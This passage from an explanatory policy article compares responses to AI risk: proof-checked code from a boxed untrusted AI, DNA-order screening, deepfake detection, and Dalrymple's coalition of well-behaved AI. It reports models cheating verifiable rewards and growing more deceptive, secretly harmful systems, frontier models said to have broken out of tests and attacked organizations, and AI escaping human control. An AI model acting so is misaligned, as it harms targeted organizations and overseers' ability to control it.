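Cybersecurity teams usually find and fix flaws one at a time. A more ambitious method is to write software with a mathematical proof that it can't fail in certain ways. David "davidad" Dalrymple worked on this as head of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the British research agency ARIA. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he describes locking an untrusted AI in a secure container, having it write a program and a proof, and using the program only if the proof checks out. People then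 have to trust only the checker and the statement of what the program should do. He calls cyberattacks "fundamentally" defendable. But the tools are still in early development, and replacing the world's existing software would take far longer than six months.

In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. President Biden's executive order on AI included rules for this screening. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the organizers gave participants synthetic DNA, but an attacker would have had to obtain it, and screening would have mattered at that step. Screening is also much cheaper than monitoring every AI model, since there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and screening for known sequences may miss new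 ones.

Other measures work regardless of which pathogen an attacker makes or how they learned to make it. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, antivirals that work against many viruses, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and that her list is only illustrative. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

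Protection against deception is weaker. A camera or program can attach a signed record of where an image came from, which helps people identify genuine recordings. But the record doesn't show whether an argument is true, and the persuasive chatbots in the British experiments used text and factual claims, not forged images. Most existing images have no such record, so an unsigned image isn't necessarily fake.

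Software that looks for signs of AI generation can be highly accurate and still give mostly false warnings when fakes are rare. China's draft would restrict the export of detectors that are at least 98 percent accurate. Suppose such a detector catches 98 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine items. If 100 out of 10,000 items are fake, it flags 98 fakes and 198 genuine items, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong.

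### Relying on well-behaved AI systems

Dalrymple has moved away from proofs and toward a more unusual plan. He agrees that a slowdown is no longer a realistic way to stop the danger, but mostly for reasons other than the publication of training methods.

From 2022 to 2025, he assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and that governments would make everyone with enough computing power follow it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he dropped this assumption partly because of a Reuters report in late 2025 about a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML's chipmaking machines. In his view, Chinese leaders have less reason to agree that everyone should slow down because they have reason to believe the project might work, and it hardly matters whether it actually does.

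He also thinks that training AI to behave well is going better than expected. If every government believed that advanced AI had at least a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, he says, agreeing not to build it would be easy. But he thinks the perceived danger has fallen since about 2024, so each side now fears its own AI less than it fears a rival secretly breaking the agreement. He adds that a frightening accident could change this.

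Dalrymple considers a US-China agreement against misuse feasible, because both countries could sign it and go on competing. Under his version, neither country would release the weights of its most advanced models, and the public would use them only through filters that block dangerous requests. China's draft includes little of this, since it makes open release easy. But the commerce ministry says it wants talks with other countries about both the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants on whether the two countries could work together against such misuse.

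Dalrymple expects harmful AI systems to appear anyway and wants well-behaved ones to form a coalition against them. He thinks the well-behaved systems will have an advantage because "every good AI is good in the same way", which makes cooperation easier. They could use the tools from his old program to prove things to each other instead of relying on promises. According to the episode's summary, he would like five to 31 centers of power with different models, instructions and cultures, so that no single traitor could do much damage.

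Diversity is essential when several AI systems make decisions together. Suppose five systems decide by majority vote and each has a 10 percent chance of being secretly harmful. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three are harmful is about 0.9 percent. If the systems share the same faults, so that either all five are harmful or none are, the probability is 10 percent, the same as for a single system. AI companies often train their systems on each other's outputs, which could pass on such faults.

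His evidence is also hard for others to check. He has questioned each new generation of models about philosophy and ethics, and says they began to show wisdom in 2025. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from over 70 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent. But he calls this evidence so personal that he "can't even transfer" it. A model trained on human writing could give wise answers without acting on them. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would presumably belong to any such coalition, broke out of tests and attacked other organizations.

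Dalrymple's view of training creates a problem for his plan. He urges developers to stop using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a model can learn to cheat the check and become more deceptive in general. He wants models to judge their own answers at length instead. If he is right, the method he warns against, which DeepSeek made public, tends to produce the kind of AI his coalition would have to fight, and any group that can afford a little further training can use it.

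Amodei argues, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States can take precautions despite competition with China. This counters the part of Dalrymple's case that depends on a race, but not his claim that rivals could hide data centers under a mountain. Hiding them would be much easier for a project with 10,000 chips than for one with a million.

### Speed, cost and control

The alternatives differ most in how soon they could help and in whether they would help with an AI that escapes human control.

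| Alternative | How soon it could help | Main cost | Foreign agreement needed | Help against misuse | Help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and releasing less | At once, for future models | Less research, competition and outside scrutiny | From every country with strong open developers | Delays it | Some, by keeping more developers away from the frontier |
| Giving defenders early access | At once | Lost sales, and unequal protection | None | Strong for hacking, weaker for biology | Little |
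| Guarding points of harm | Months for screening, years for vaccines and new software | Public spending | Little, except for DNA suppliers | Strong where the protection is in place | Little, unless the AI needs the same routes |
| A coalition of well-behaved AI | Unknown | People give up decisions to AI | None | Uncertain | Strong only if the AI is as good as Dalrymple believes |

Early access and protective measures address risks from the people who use a model, but do much less about risks from the model itself. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

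She also distinguishes two policy targets. One is a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, which keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. The other is the frontier, which still takes an enormous number of chips to reach. Chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit the number of groups able to build frontier models. A pause also targets the frontier, so downloadable models undermine it less when its purpose is to prevent loss of control.

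Dalrymple's plan is the only one of the four aimed directly at AI that acts against people. But he considers it inevitable that biological humans will have no power in 100 years, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because people could flourish without being in charge. Many supporters of a pause want humans to stay in charge, so they would reject that outcome even if every AI in the coalition behaved perfectly.
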